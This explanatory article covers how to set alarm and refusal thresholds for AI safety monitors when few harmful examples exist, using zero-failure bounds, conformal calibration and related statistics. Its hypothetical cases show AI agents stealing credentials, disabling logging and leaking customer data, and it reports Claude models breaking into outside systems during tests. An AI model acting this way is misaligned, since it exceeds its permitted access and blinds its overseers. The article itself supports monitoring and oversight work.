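# Setting Safety Thresholds from Very Few Examples, and What to Do When a Later Case Fails

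## What a threshold does and what a few cases can show

Companies that build and run AI systems score things such as user requests, records of tasks that AI agents have finished, and newly trained models. A higher score means more suspicious or more capable, depending on what the company measures. A safety threshold is the score that triggers a set action, such as refusing the request, alerting a human reviewer, or requiring the company to put stronger safeguards in place before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, argues for setting thresholds in advance because decisions about safeguards otherwise tend to become ad hoc.

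Somebody has to choose the number, though, and often has only a handful of relevant cases to go on.

Suppose a software company lets AI agents write and run code on its own machines. A second language model, the monitor, reads the transcript of each finished task and scores it from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating more danger. Security staff have confirmed 20 past transcripts as harmful. In one, an agent copied credentials it was not allowed to access; in another, an agent switched off a logging tool. These 20 are the harmful part of the team's calibration set, the labelled cases reserved for choosing a threshold and not used to build the monitor. The lowest score among them is 63, so the team sets the alarm threshold at 60, which flags all 20.

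With this threshold, the monitor would still miss a harmful transcript that scores 55 and raise a false alarm for a harmless one that scores 70. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch more harmful transcripts but also send more harmless ones to the reviewers. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the monitor separates the two groups perfectly.

A monitor can also rank cases well and still offer no useful threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations while the model worked as an agent. One of them ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent tried something unsafe. Two other monitors, at thresholds meant for 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases.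 (Gao had required 40 unsafe cases in advance and therefore treats this test as under-supported.)

### Requests, transcripts and whole models

A refusal threshold acts on a single request, or on a conversation where users might spread one request over several turns. False alarms come to light quickly because a chemistry student who is wrongly refused notices at once. Misses are harder to detect because a user who obtained dangerous instructions has no reason to report it. Which error is worse depends on the subject. A company may well prefer to let some crude jokes through, but for help with a pathogen, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Misses can go unnoticed even through a formal review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 while the filters were still off,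 and later raised its assessment of that month's risk from "very low" to "low". The fault there was that the filters were not running, but a badly set threshold could go unnoticed in the same way.

A team setting a monitor threshold has to decide what counts as one case. In the example, one case is one transcript. If a monitor checks an agent at every step and gives a false alarm at 5% of harmless steps, a harmless task of ten steps has a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm, and a task of twenty steps has a 64% chance. Gao calculates these figures by assuming that false alarms at different steps are independent. A team that measures errors per step but pays its reviewers per task will badly underestimate the cost of review.

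A miss lets a harmful action pass, which is usually the worse error, but false alarms set a practical limit because people have to read them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe behaviour. Reviewers discover a false alarm as soon as they open the transcript, but a miss can go unnoticed for months. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had overlooked another set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, surfaced only in August.

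A capability threshold applies to a whole model's score on a test. A score above the threshold counts as evidence that the model could, for instance, give real help to somebody building a biological weapon. Each model is one case, however many questions the test contains, and a company trains only a few such models a year. A false alarm causes delay and unneeded safeguards. A miss means that a dangerous model goes into general use without the safeguards it needs, and the error may stay hidden until somebody uses the model to do harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that harms without a clear onset take longer to detect, and asks organisations to write down in advance how many errors of each kind they will tolerate.

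That tolerance is hard to state as a number for a capability threshold. Aviation regulators can set a permitted rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have long records of failures, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers have no comparable history. This is one reason most safety frameworks define their thresholds by what a model can do, which is easier to measure than the risk it creates. Without that history, a company may also have no confirmed dangerous model with which to check its threshold. Testing one model on twenty tasks can show how often it succeeds, but not how many dangerous models the threshold would pass.

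### Why the harmful cases are few

Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, and confirming it takes skilled people. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it found no further case. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI checked tens of millions of records from its own coding agents over five months and found no real conversation at the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

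Harmless transcripts, by contrast, accumulate every day, so teams often use them to set the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses only the scores on harmless records and picks the threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit. If 100 of 10,000 independent harmless transcripts score above the threshold, a team can estimate its false-alarm rate at 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. However, a monitor with a coarse scale may not allow a low false-alarm rate. If 3% of harmless transcripts receive the top score, every threshold that raises any alarm has a false-alarm rate of at least 3%.

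None of this reveals how many harmful transcripts score below the cut-off. For that the team needs harmful transcripts, and it has 20.

### What twenty clean cases can rule out

The true miss rate, p, is the share of all harmful transcripts, including future ones, that would score below the threshold. The monitor catches any one harmful transcript drawn at random with probability 1 − p. If the 20 cases are independent draws from that population, the monitor catches all of them with probability (1 − p)²⁰.

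Now try some values. A monitor that misses 30% of harmful transcripts would almost never catch 20 in a row; the chance is under one in a thousand. One that misses 10% would manage it 12% of the time, and one that misses 5% would manage it 36% of the time. So a clean record on 20 cases makes a miss rate of 30% very hard to believe and leaves 5% entirely plausible. The usual convention draws the line where the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

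(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 independent cases without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 13.9%. The formula for this limit is standard in medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive it in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. They also rearrange it to calculate how many cases a trial needs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below some limit L, a team needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L) cases, all without a miss.

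| Clean cases, no miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Limits of 20%, 10% and 5% thus need 14, 29 and 59 clean cases, the same counts that Thai and Nguyen (2026) reach for false alarms in industrial inspection in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* The last column uses an approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so the equation simplifies to p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries. Depending on the series, the true injury rate could still have been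 as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms when independent harmless cases are hard to obtain. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 such cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

The limit still holds if the team in the example looked at the 20 scores before choosing 60, as long as the monitor itself was already final. Choosing the threshold this way would guarantee a clean record on those 20 cases, but the theory of ranked samples gives the same limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for a threshold placed exactly at the lowest of n harmful scores. A lower threshold cannot miss more harmful cases.

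Catching all 20 is weaker evidence if the monitor was chosen from many versions for doing so, because with enough versions one of them will catch all 20 by luck. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared 315 candidate rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier, and tightened the confidence level for each so that all 315 limits would hold at the same time. With that correction, even a flawless record needs 171 cases to support a 5% limit, instead of 59. Two of the five scores tested could not support the 5% limit with 250 calibration images.

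### Error bars at this size

The zero-miss formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and covers any number of misses. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more misses than were observed. Software computes this limit as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, for k misses in n cases. Many programs report a two-sided interval by default, which allows only 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit for no misses in 20 cases is 17% instead of 14%.

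Published test results for language models usually come with a different kind of error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a standard error based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. For a proportion q measured on n cases, the 95% interval is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). This advice is meant for tests with many questions. If a test finds no misses, the measured miss rate q is 0 and the interval has zero width, which implies that the miss rate is exactly zero with no uncertainty. For a model that solves 19 of 20 test tasks, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%.

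Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both absurdities in results from a real 20-question test of tool use. To measure how much the problem matters away from the extremes, they simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true success rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The bell-curve intervals contained it less often than they should have at every size. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

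For general use, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older approximation that works well on small samples, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a limit on misses, the extra width seems worth having. Wilson's one-sided 95% upper limit for no misses in 20 cases is about 12%, but a monitor that misses 13% of harmful cases would still catch all 20 about 6% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% limit should allow.

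Bayesian statisticians raise a deeper objection. A 95% limit means that teams following the same procedure will get a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular monitor misses fewer than 14% of cases. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each miss rate was before the data came in. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the result then depends on the prior. With no events in 20 trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 13.3%. Other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral put the upper limit lower, in some cases arbitrarily close to zero.

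Winkler and his co-authors recommend basing the prior on what is already known. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. A prior based on the old agent's known risk, 1.5 in 1,000, lowers that limit to 0.11%. They also warn that using a cautious limit in further calculations can make the result less cautious. For example, a team that assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will rate each alarm as less likely to be real, and may dismiss one that deserved attention.

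The point is fair, but a monitor for AI agents seldom has a well-studied predecessor on which to base a prior. Nobody knows the miss rate of last year's monitor to within a factor of ten, so an informative prior would be mostly somebody's opinion, and with 20 cases that opinion would strongly influence the estimate.

### Independent cases and exchangeable ones

All these limits are valid only if the 20 cases are drawn independently from the same population as future cases. If the 20 transcripts came from five incidents, four from each, and the transcripts within an incident are nearly identical, the effective n is closer to 5 than to 20, and the limit is closer to 45% than to 14%.

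A weaker assumption is exchangeability. The 20 calibration cases and the next harmful case are exchangeable if every order is equally probable, so that nobody could do better than chance at picking out the new case from the scores. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. For example, if a coin toss decides whether all 21 cases come from a crude type of attack or a subtle one, the cases are exchangeable because their order carries no information. Yet 20 clean results on crude attacks would amount to little more than one observation. Conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from the ranks of the scores, needs only exchangeability for its basic guarantee, but as Gao notes, exchangeability without independence is not enough for a 95% limit of the kind derived above.

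Confirmed cases can easily fail even the weaker test, because somebody had to notice them. OpenAI found that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders can learn little from this if employees catch only the obvious cases. Similarly, if security staff found the 20 transcripts in the example because the agent had been clumsy, the 14% is an upper limit only on how often the monitor misses clumsy agents.

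### Two decisions

The team now has to decide whether to leave the alarm at 60. It can look for a statistical guarantee and accept whatever limit 20 cases will support. It can rely mainly on committing to the threshold and the planned response before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can change them to fit the outcome. Or it can ask people who know the system how far below 63 the alarm should be, and add a margin for what the 20 cases do not cover. The team can combine these approaches, but people who work on AI safety disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

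The team faces the other decision some months later, when a reviewer opens a transcript for an unrelated reason and finds that an agent had been copying customer data in small pieces. The monitor had given the transcript a score of 41, too low to be flagged. The team could lower the threshold to 40 and review more false alarms. Or it could treat the score as a sign that the monitor is measuring the wrong thing, and reconsider the monitor's design before changing the threshold.

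## The case for a statistical guarantee

A team that wants a guarantee has to decide what share of harmful transcripts it can tolerate missing before it sets a threshold. The team in the example picked a round number just below the lowest of its 20 harmful scores, without stating how many misses it could accept. With conformal calibration, the team first chooses a tolerable share, say 5%, and then applies a fixed rule that turns the scores into a threshold. The method is based on conformal prediction, a theory that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It works with any scorer, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands, and its guarantee is as valid for 20 cases as for 20,000.

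### From ranks to a threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The "split" separates the calibration cases from the cases that went into building the scorer. For the monitor in the example, the procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the monitor. From here on, nobody changes the model, its prompt or the way it turns a transcript into a number.
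2. Run the frozen monitor on the 20 harmful transcripts and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the tolerated miss rate, α, by n + 1, where n is the number of harmful cases, and round down. The result is a rank, and the score at that rank (statisticians call it an order statistic) becomes the threshold. For α = 5%, 21 × 0.05 = 1.05, so the threshold is the lowest score, 63. For α = 10%, it is the second lowest.
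4. Raise an alarm for every new transcript that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose a 21st harmful transcript arrives. If the 21 cases are exchangeable, its score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. An alarm set at 63 misses it only if it scores lower than all the others, which has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. More generally, a threshold at the j-th lowest of n harmful scores misses the next harmful case with probability at most j/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this probability, because a score equal to the threshold sets off the alarm. The team's actual threshold of 60 is slightly more cautious than 63, so the same bound applies.

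The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds whatever their distribution. The scores could cluster near 90 with a few outliers, or form two separate groups. Squaring every score would change the distribution but leave every rank and decision the same. A team could instead fit a bell curve to the 20 scores and set the alarm 1.64 standard deviations below their average. It would also expect to miss 5%, but only if harmful scores follow a bell curve. A small group of subtle attacks with low scores would be enough to break that assumption.

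The bound also holds for a poor monitor. A monitor that assigned random scores would still satisfy it, though to catch about 95% of harmful transcripts it would have to flag about 95% of the harmless ones too. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any score, but the score determines whether the results are useful. This appeals to safety teams because a poor monitor then shows up as many false alarms rather than many unnoticed misses.

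To limit false alarms, the team applies the same procedure to harmless transcripts, counting down from the highest score. With 10,000 harmless transcripts and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1%, the team raises an alarm only for scores above the 100th highest.

The guarantee has to hold separately for harmful and harmless transcripts. If one transcript in 100 is harmful, a monitor that flags nothing misses every harmful one but is still right 99% of the time, so it would meet a 5% limit on the overall error rate. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to make the guarantee hold within each class, which requires enough calibration cases from each.

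After both calibrations, the two limits may be compatible. If the harmless transcripts allow any threshold of 58 or more and the harmful ones allow any threshold up to 63, then 60 satisfies both. But if the harmless transcripts require at least 72, no single threshold satisfies both, and a score of 66 would not be unusual in either group. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) treats such cases as a separate region where both labels remain possible. The team might send these transcripts to a quick first check instead of a full review.

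### An average over many teams

The figure of 1/21 is the average true miss rate we would expect if a thousand companies used the same monitor and each set its alarm at the lowest score among its own 20 harmful transcripts from the same population. Some of them would happen to collect 20 blatant cases, set the threshold too high, and miss far more.

The spread has an exact form if the cases are independent draws and ties are negligible. Take any harmful score and ask what share of all harmful transcripts score lower. For a randomly drawn harmful transcript, this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. With the alarm at the lowest calibration score, the true miss rate is exactly this share for the lowest of the 20, in other words the smallest of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1. It exceeds some value t only if all 20 numbers do:

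P(true miss rate > t) = (1 − t)²⁰

The true rate therefore exceeds 5% with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, and exceeds 10% with probability 0.90²⁰, about 12%. Half the companies would have a rate below 3.4%, and one in twenty would have a rate above 13.9%, the same limit given by a clean record on 20 cases.

In general, the j-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. Its average is j/(n + 1), as in the rank result. For the lowest of 20 scores, the distribution is Beta(1, 20), and the formula above gives its upper tail.

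Statisticians call a guarantee about the average miss rate "marginal", and one about the particular threshold a team ends up with "calibration-conditional" or "training-conditional". With n harmful cases, a guarantee of at most 5% on average requires 1/(n + 1) to be no more than 0.05, so 19 cases are enough. To be 95% confident that this monitor at this threshold misses at most 5%, the team needs 59 cases, the same number as for a 5% limit from a clean record. A team with exactly 19 cases can guarantee 5% on average, but there is a 38% chance that its own threshold has a higher miss rate.

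A company that recalibrates every week, or runs hundreds of monitors, can reasonably care about the average, because its overall record will be close to it. But a team that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year gets a single draw from the Beta distribution. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, raise the same objection for engineering models, such as those of stress in aircraft parts, where data on a particular region can be very sparse. They propose a guarantee for the single predictor that the engineers will use. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reviewed earlier work and reported that split conformal was the only distribution-free method with a known finite-sample result of this kind. Work on this stronger guarantee continues, most recently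 in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026).

### Correcting the rank

Zwart's Small-Sample Beta Correction (SSBC) uses the Beta distribution in reverse. The team names both a tolerated miss rate and a confidence level. The procedure then tries the ranks in turn and keeps the least cautious one for which the Beta distribution gives at least the required probability of staying within the tolerated rate. Applied to the 20 harmful transcripts at 95% confidence, it gives the following:

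| Tolerated miss rate | Ordinary rule sets the alarm at | Chance the true rate is higher | SSBC sets the alarm at | Chance the true rate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | lowest score | 36% | no threshold possible | – |
| 10% | 2nd lowest | 39% | no threshold possible | – |
| 15% | 3rd lowest | 40% | lowest score | 4% |
| 20% | 4th lowest | 41% | lowest score | 1% |
| 25% | 5th lowest | 41% | 2nd lowest | 2% |

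Zwart checked the correction in a simulation with a million calibration draws for each sample size, a tolerated error rate of 10% and a confidence level of 90%. With 100 calibration cases, the ordinary rule's error rate over the next 100 cases exceeded 10% about 41% of the time. SSBC's did so 9.6% of the time, close to the 10% that a 90% confidence level permits. DKWM, a commonly used general-purpose bound, exceeded the limit only 0.04% of the time, so it was far more cautious than required. With 500 calibration cases, the ordinary rule still exceeded the limit about 42% of the time, although more data does reduce the size of the overshoot.

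The correction can leave more cases without a clear verdict. On Tox21, a collection of chemicals with toxicity results, a prediction could include one label, both or neither, and the average number of labels rose from 1.41 under the ordinary rule to 1.54 under SSBC. The effect is largest when calibration cases are scarce. In an example from SSBC's *Theory and Deployment Guide*, a 10% target becomes 8.7% for a class with 908 calibration cases and 6.5% for a class with 92.

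Zwart also warns against reusing the calibration cases to estimate how the system will behave in practice. Those cases determined the threshold, so they are no longer a fair test of it. The estimate should come from a separate audit set. The team in the example has too few harmful transcripts to set any aside for this, but it has thousands of harmless ones and can use some of them to estimate how many alarms reviewers will face.

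### With too few cases

Suppose the team had only ten harmful transcripts and still wanted to miss at most 5% on average. Then 11 × 0.05 = 0.55, which rounds down to zero, and no score has rank zero. The only threshold that satisfies the bound lies below every possible score, so the monitor flags everything. SSBC needs even more cases. It returns "infeasible" whenever the tolerated miss rate is below the upper confidence limit for a record with no misses. For 20 cases, that limit is 13.9% at 95% confidence.

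Having too few harmless cases causes the opposite failure, in which the monitor never raises an alarm. With 50 harmless transcripts and a 1% limit on false alarms, the procedure sets the threshold above every possible score. That threshold keeps false alarms under 1%, but a team that automated the procedure without checking for this problem could disable its monitor. Under a 1% limit, the procedure needs at least 99 harmless cases before the monitor can raise any alarm.

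A team with ten cases is short of evidence whichever method it uses, and a threshold of 60 chosen by eye rests on the same few transcripts as a calculated one. Critics can fairly say that a method that ends in "flag everything" isn't much help to such a team, but the calculation at least shows that the team cannot yet support a 5% limit. The team can then collect more cases, accept a weaker limit, or review everything for a while. For capability thresholds, there are usually no cases at all, since a company with no confirmed dangerous models has no scores to rank.

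### Harms of different sizes

So far a miss has been a yes-or-no matter. In practice an alarm that comes after an agent has copied 50 customer records is much better than one that comes after 50,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of any size up to some maximum B, provided that greater caution never increases the loss. Write λ for the level of caution, so that a larger λ means a lower alarm threshold, and R(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration cases. The team picks the smallest λ for which

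(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the next case, which hasn't happened yet. If the team could see that case too, it would choose the least cautious setting at which the n + 1 losses averaged no more than α. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be that average. The team can't see that case, so it assumes the worst possible loss, B. This can only make the setting more cautious, and more caution never increases the loss.

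When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula for the 20 transcripts reduces to (misses + 1)/21 ≤ α, which gives the same thresholds as before. The loss can also be the share of customer records that an agent copies before the alarm goes off. To keep this share below 10% on average, the team must choose a threshold at which the 20 known cases average 5.5% or less. With 1,000 cases, an average of 9.91% or less would be enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, calibrating on 1,000 images with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%.

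The correction term becomes a problem when the worst case is much worse than the typical one. If the worst leak would cost $10 million, the correction term, B/(n + 1), is about $476,000 with 20 cases. The method could not certify an expected loss below that figure even if the 20 known incidents had cost nothing. A team therefore needs more cases as the worst possible loss grows.

The formula also fails for losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases. One example is the share of alarms that are false, because a higher threshold removes true alarms along with false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the team sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to such losses.

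### Testing candidate thresholds

Much the same group had already published a method without this restriction. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. A team using the method lists its candidate thresholds and presumes that each one is unsafe, meaning that its true error rate is above α. It then calculates a p-value for each candidate, which for misses is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true rate were exactly α. If the p-value is small enough, the team rejects the presumption and the threshold passes. This gives a calibration-conditional guarantee that, with a confidence the team chooses in advance, every threshold that passes has an error rate of at most α.

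The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to allow for lucky passes, and it divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For ten candidates and 95% confidence, a candidate passes only if its p-value is 0.5% or less. With 20 transcripts, even a perfect record would then support a limit no lower than about 23%.

Fixed sequence testing avoids most of this loss. Before looking at the calibration data, the team decides on an order for testing the thresholds, usually from most to least cautious. It stops at the first failure, which lets it test every candidate at the full 5% level. Suppose it tolerates a 15% miss rate and tries thresholds of 10, 15, 20 and so on. Up to 60, the monitor catches all 20 transcripts, so the p-value is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, and each candidate passes. At 65, the monitor misses at least the transcript that scored 63, so the p-value rises to 18% or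 more and the procedure stops. The team may use any threshold up to 60, the one it chose by eye, with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 15%.

The same approach can handle several limits and several settings at once. A team with two monitors could test pairs of thresholds for both misses and false alarms and keep only the pairs that pass both tests. Like the limit from a clean record, though, this approach requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

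### Adding reference scores

With 20 harmful cases, the available miss rates come in steps of 1/21, nearly five percentage points. A team that wants an average miss rate of 8% therefore has to use 4.8%, which may cause many extra false alarms. *RSA-CP* (Bhagwat, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses this by supplementing the few real calibration scores with a larger number of reference scores. These can come from simulators, fitted models, previous studies or even a random number generator. For the monitor, they might be the scores of 500 simulated attacks.

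The method sorts the real scores together with the reference scores from simulated attacks. It uses the probabilities of the real scores' positions to calculate a window of ranks, and then a threshold that allows for the uncertainty. Treating the two kinds of score as one sample would be unsafe if the simulated attacks were easier to catch. An optional step uses optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another, to stretch or shift the real scores so that they line up better with the reference scores, without changing the order of the real scores.

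Bhagwat and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the error rate for any set of reference scores. The gap between the actual rate and the target is at most 1/(m + N + 1), for m real and N reference scores, plus a term for the mismatch between the real and reference scores. With 20 real scores and 500 perfectly matched simulated ones, the gap would be at most about 0.2 percentage points. In their tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method gave more precise predictions than split conformal and kept the error rate close to the target. But the benefit depends on a close match, and 20 real transcripts are hardly enough to tell whether simulated attacks resemble real ones. The guarantee also still holds only on average.

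### A trial on email

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tried conformal calibration on separating legitimate emails from phishing and spam, a task that resembles monitoring. They gathered 39,935 emails from public archives and compared three scorers. One was BERT, a small language model they trained for the task. The others were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general-purpose models they simply asked for the probability that an email was phishing. They set aside 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and tested on 7,991 other emails, of which 3,911 were legitimate.

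For each new email, Bista and colleagues counted how many of the 2,000 calibration emails scored at least as high, added one, and divided by 2,001. The result is the conformal p-value, and a small value means that few legitimate emails look as suspicious. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the system acts only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. They also used the usual alternative, choosing a threshold on a validation set, with 3,742 emails, of which 1,705 were legitimate.

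| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, validation threshold | Harmful emails caught | False alarms, conformal | Harmful emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept all three scorers under 1%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard techniques for turning scores into better probabilities, made no difference for Claude and GPT-4o. Both relabel scores without changing their order. Claude used only 11 distinct scores, so a threshold could fall in only a few places, and relabelling the scores did not add any more.

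This comparison is weaker evidence for conformal calibration than it looks. With 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, bad luck alone could hardly turn a 1% false-alarm rate into 4%. More likely, a large block of emails shared the same score right at the 1% mark, and the validation method put the whole block on the wrong side of the threshold. A team that handled ties carefully might have got the same threshold without any conformal theory. Bista and colleagues point out that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the conformal one exactly, but they claim that their rule has the advantage of finding it in advance.

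Coarse scores also explain GPT-4o's poor result. Its threshold was the same for every target from 0.1% to 1% because no usable score lay in between, and at that threshold it let through almost half the harmful emails. Bista and colleagues would reject it as a scorer for this purpose. They then ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers. A single run produced 33 distinct scores and caught 28.5% of harmful emails, while averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2%. False alarms were about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random raised the share caught to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, which would be hard to explain to someone whose email the system blocked.

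Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter when harmful cases are rare. With phishing at 2% of all email, the conformal threshold for BERT cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. The bound still depends on the calibration emails resembling later ones. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on those from another, the false-alarm rate rose to 2.1%.

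They also repeated the BERT calibration with fewer emails. The average false-alarm rate was 0.6% at every size, but the standard deviation between draws was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples and having people review every case until a new system has that many. Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest about 1,000 as a rule of thumb, because actual coverage is then usually between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

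Even with a thousand cases, the Beta distribution for a scorer without ties gives a 46% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%, though seldom by much. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, a team would have to move the threshold from the tenth-highest of the 1,000 harmless scores to the fifth-highest. The advice also concerns only harmless examples, and ConformalGuard offers no guarantee about how many harmful emails get through.

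### Refusal thresholds

A company that decides which requests its chatbot should refuse is often better placed than the team with the agent monitor, because it can collect or write relevant examples. Angelopoulos and Bates work through a similar problem, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used harmless comments to set an existing classifier's threshold, with a 10% limit on false alarms, and the classifier then caught 70% of the toxic comments. The guarantee covered the limit on false alarms but not the detection rate, which they measured.

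Suppose a company has a classifier that scores conversations for signs that someone wants help with a dangerous pathogen. Specialists confirm that 500 conversations with biology students and researchers are harmless. If the company is willing to refuse 2% of such conversations by mistake, it sets the refusal threshold at the tenth-highest of the 500 scores and refuses anything above it. With pathogens, though, missing a harmful conversation is worse than refusing a harmless one. The company needs 99 harmful examples to miss at most 1% of harmful conversations on average, and 299 to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%. Specialists could write that many, but the bound would then apply only to conversations like theirs, and real attackers may write differently.

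The company should count each conversation as one case and use the classifier's highest score in that conversation, so that the bound also covers users who spread a request over several turns.

One threshold for all subjects could satisfy an overall limit while doing badly on the subject that matters most. A classifier might catch every request for help with fraud and miss most of those about pathogens. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately where such differences matter, which multiplies the number of examples needed. With five subjects and a 5% limit on misses for each, a guarantee that holds on average needs 95 harmful examples in total, and 95% confidence in each subject needs 295.

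A system can also have more than two responses. Bista and colleagues sort emails by p-value. Emails above 10% go through, those between 1% and 10% go to an analyst, those between 0.5% and 1% go to a specialist, and the system blocks those at 0.5% or below. A chatbot could similarly answer in full, answer without the sensitive details, or refuse. With 500 harmless conversations, the company could guarantee that on average no more than 10% of harmless users get less than a full answer and no more than 2% get a refusal.

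## The case for fixing the rule in advance

The bounds from conformal calibration hold only if the team froze the monitor first and then used every confirmed harmful transcript. An outsider can't check either condition from the threshold and the bound, because a team that discarded four earlier versions of the monitor, or left out the one transcript that spoiled its record, would report the same numbers as a team that did neither. Preregistration addresses this by having the team record the test, the threshold and the planned response before anyone sees the results, in a place that stamps the date and prevents later edits.

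### From drug trials to psychology

Medicine was the first field to fix the rule in advance, by registering trials. A trial of a heart drug might measure blood pressure, chest pain, hospital visits and deaths, and researchers who can choose the main outcome afterwards will often find one that improved. Registration requires them to name the main outcome beforehand. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries.

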